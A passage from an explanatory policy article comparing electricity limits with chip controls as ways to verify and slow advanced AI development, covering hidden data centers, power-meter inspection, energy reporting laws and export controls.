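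Better chips and algorithms make the problem harder every year. At the rates in the power-cap calculation, a capability that takes 1 GW today would take less than 10 MW in a little over two years. Inspectors could still see the leading developers' sites, because those keep growing. Resilience reports that Nvidia has announced a data center 100 times as large as the biggest one in 2010. But a country two or three years behind could train a dangerous model at a site that satellites would miss.

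A government can also hide a larger site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW and notes that reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate that much. Koopmanschap and Barten think hiding 100,000 chips would be difficult but cannot rule it out.

### Checking what a known site does

Once inspectors know about a site, they can measure its power use directly. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance, with satellite images only as a supplement. In one, inspectors use sensors such as power meters to estimate how much computing a site has done, then compare the estimate with the work its owner has declared. The others are security features in chips, devices that monitor data traffic, whistleblowers, staff interviews and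 intelligence work.

Suppose a site draws 100 MW for 90 days, but the declared work should have needed only 70 MW. The extra 30 MW adds up to 65 GWh, enough for a secret training run of about 5 × 10²⁵ operations at DeepSeek-V3's energy use per operation. Faulty equipment or inefficient software could also explain the difference. Baker and colleagues say researchers still need better estimates of how much power a given AI task requires.

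Inspectors could build on existing and proposed reporting rules. A 2024 EU regulation requires data centers with at least 500 kW of computing equipment to report their energy use every year. Sanders's bill would require quarterly public reports on each American AI data center and would let the Department of Energy inspect sites and issue subpoenas. Newsweek reports that the GRID Act, from Josh Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal, would make data centers disclose their current and future utility use. These rules would show how much electricity a site used, but not whether it was training a model or answering users' questions.

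### Controlling electricity compared with controlling chips

Restricting electricity has some practical advantages for a government that wants to slow AI. Large sites are hard to hide, and they usually need building permits and a grid connection, so officials already have a chance to impose conditions. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) recommends making environmental assessments a condition for major expansions of AI infrastructure. Construction also takes time, though Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that some of the largest sites take less than two years.

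Controlling AI through electricity is difficult because electricity has so many suppliers. A company that cannot get a grid connection can buy gas turbines, or solar panels and batteries. Advanced chips depend on far fewer companies. Koopmanschap and Barten, drawing partly on a 2024 paper by Girish Sastry and colleagues, note that TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and that only three companies make the high-speed memory AI chips need. Only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could follow each new AI chip from the factory to a registered data center.

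A government could instead try to control gas turbines and large transformers, which are also scarce. But hospitals, factories and whole cities use the same equipment, so these controls would hurt many people who have nothing to do with AI, while rules on AI chips can be much narrower.

Companies can also build where power is available, as they did in Johor after Singapore's pause. Purser notes that data center capacity in the Middle East could grow from 1 GW to 3.3 GW in five years. To prevent such moves, Sanders's bill would ban exports of chips and computers for large-scale AI to countries without comparable laws, so its limit on buildings depends on controlling chips.

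Purser doubts that other countries would adopt American rules on union labor to get chips. A simple solution is to make exports depend only on safety rules. She also warns that long-lasting export controls push countries such as China to develop their own chips. This problem is harder to solve, because any country that expects to lose access to chips has a reason to make them. An international agreement would reduce that incentive, but only if the countries with spare power and chip factories joined.

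Limits on new chips do not affect those already in use. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips, of which it traced 15.7 million to their owners. They think most of the rest could be traced, which would leave around a million with unknown owners. Better algorithms will also let those chips train more capable models, which would weaken chip controls just as it would weaken a power cap.

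Restricting electricity could help slow or control advanced AI, since even an old or smuggled chip needs power to run. Koopmanschap and Barten propose gathering all AI chips in monitored buildings, so that inspectors could cut the power to a whole site from one point if other checks failed. This would give a government a quick way to stop a dangerous training run, but only at a site it already knew about and could enter.
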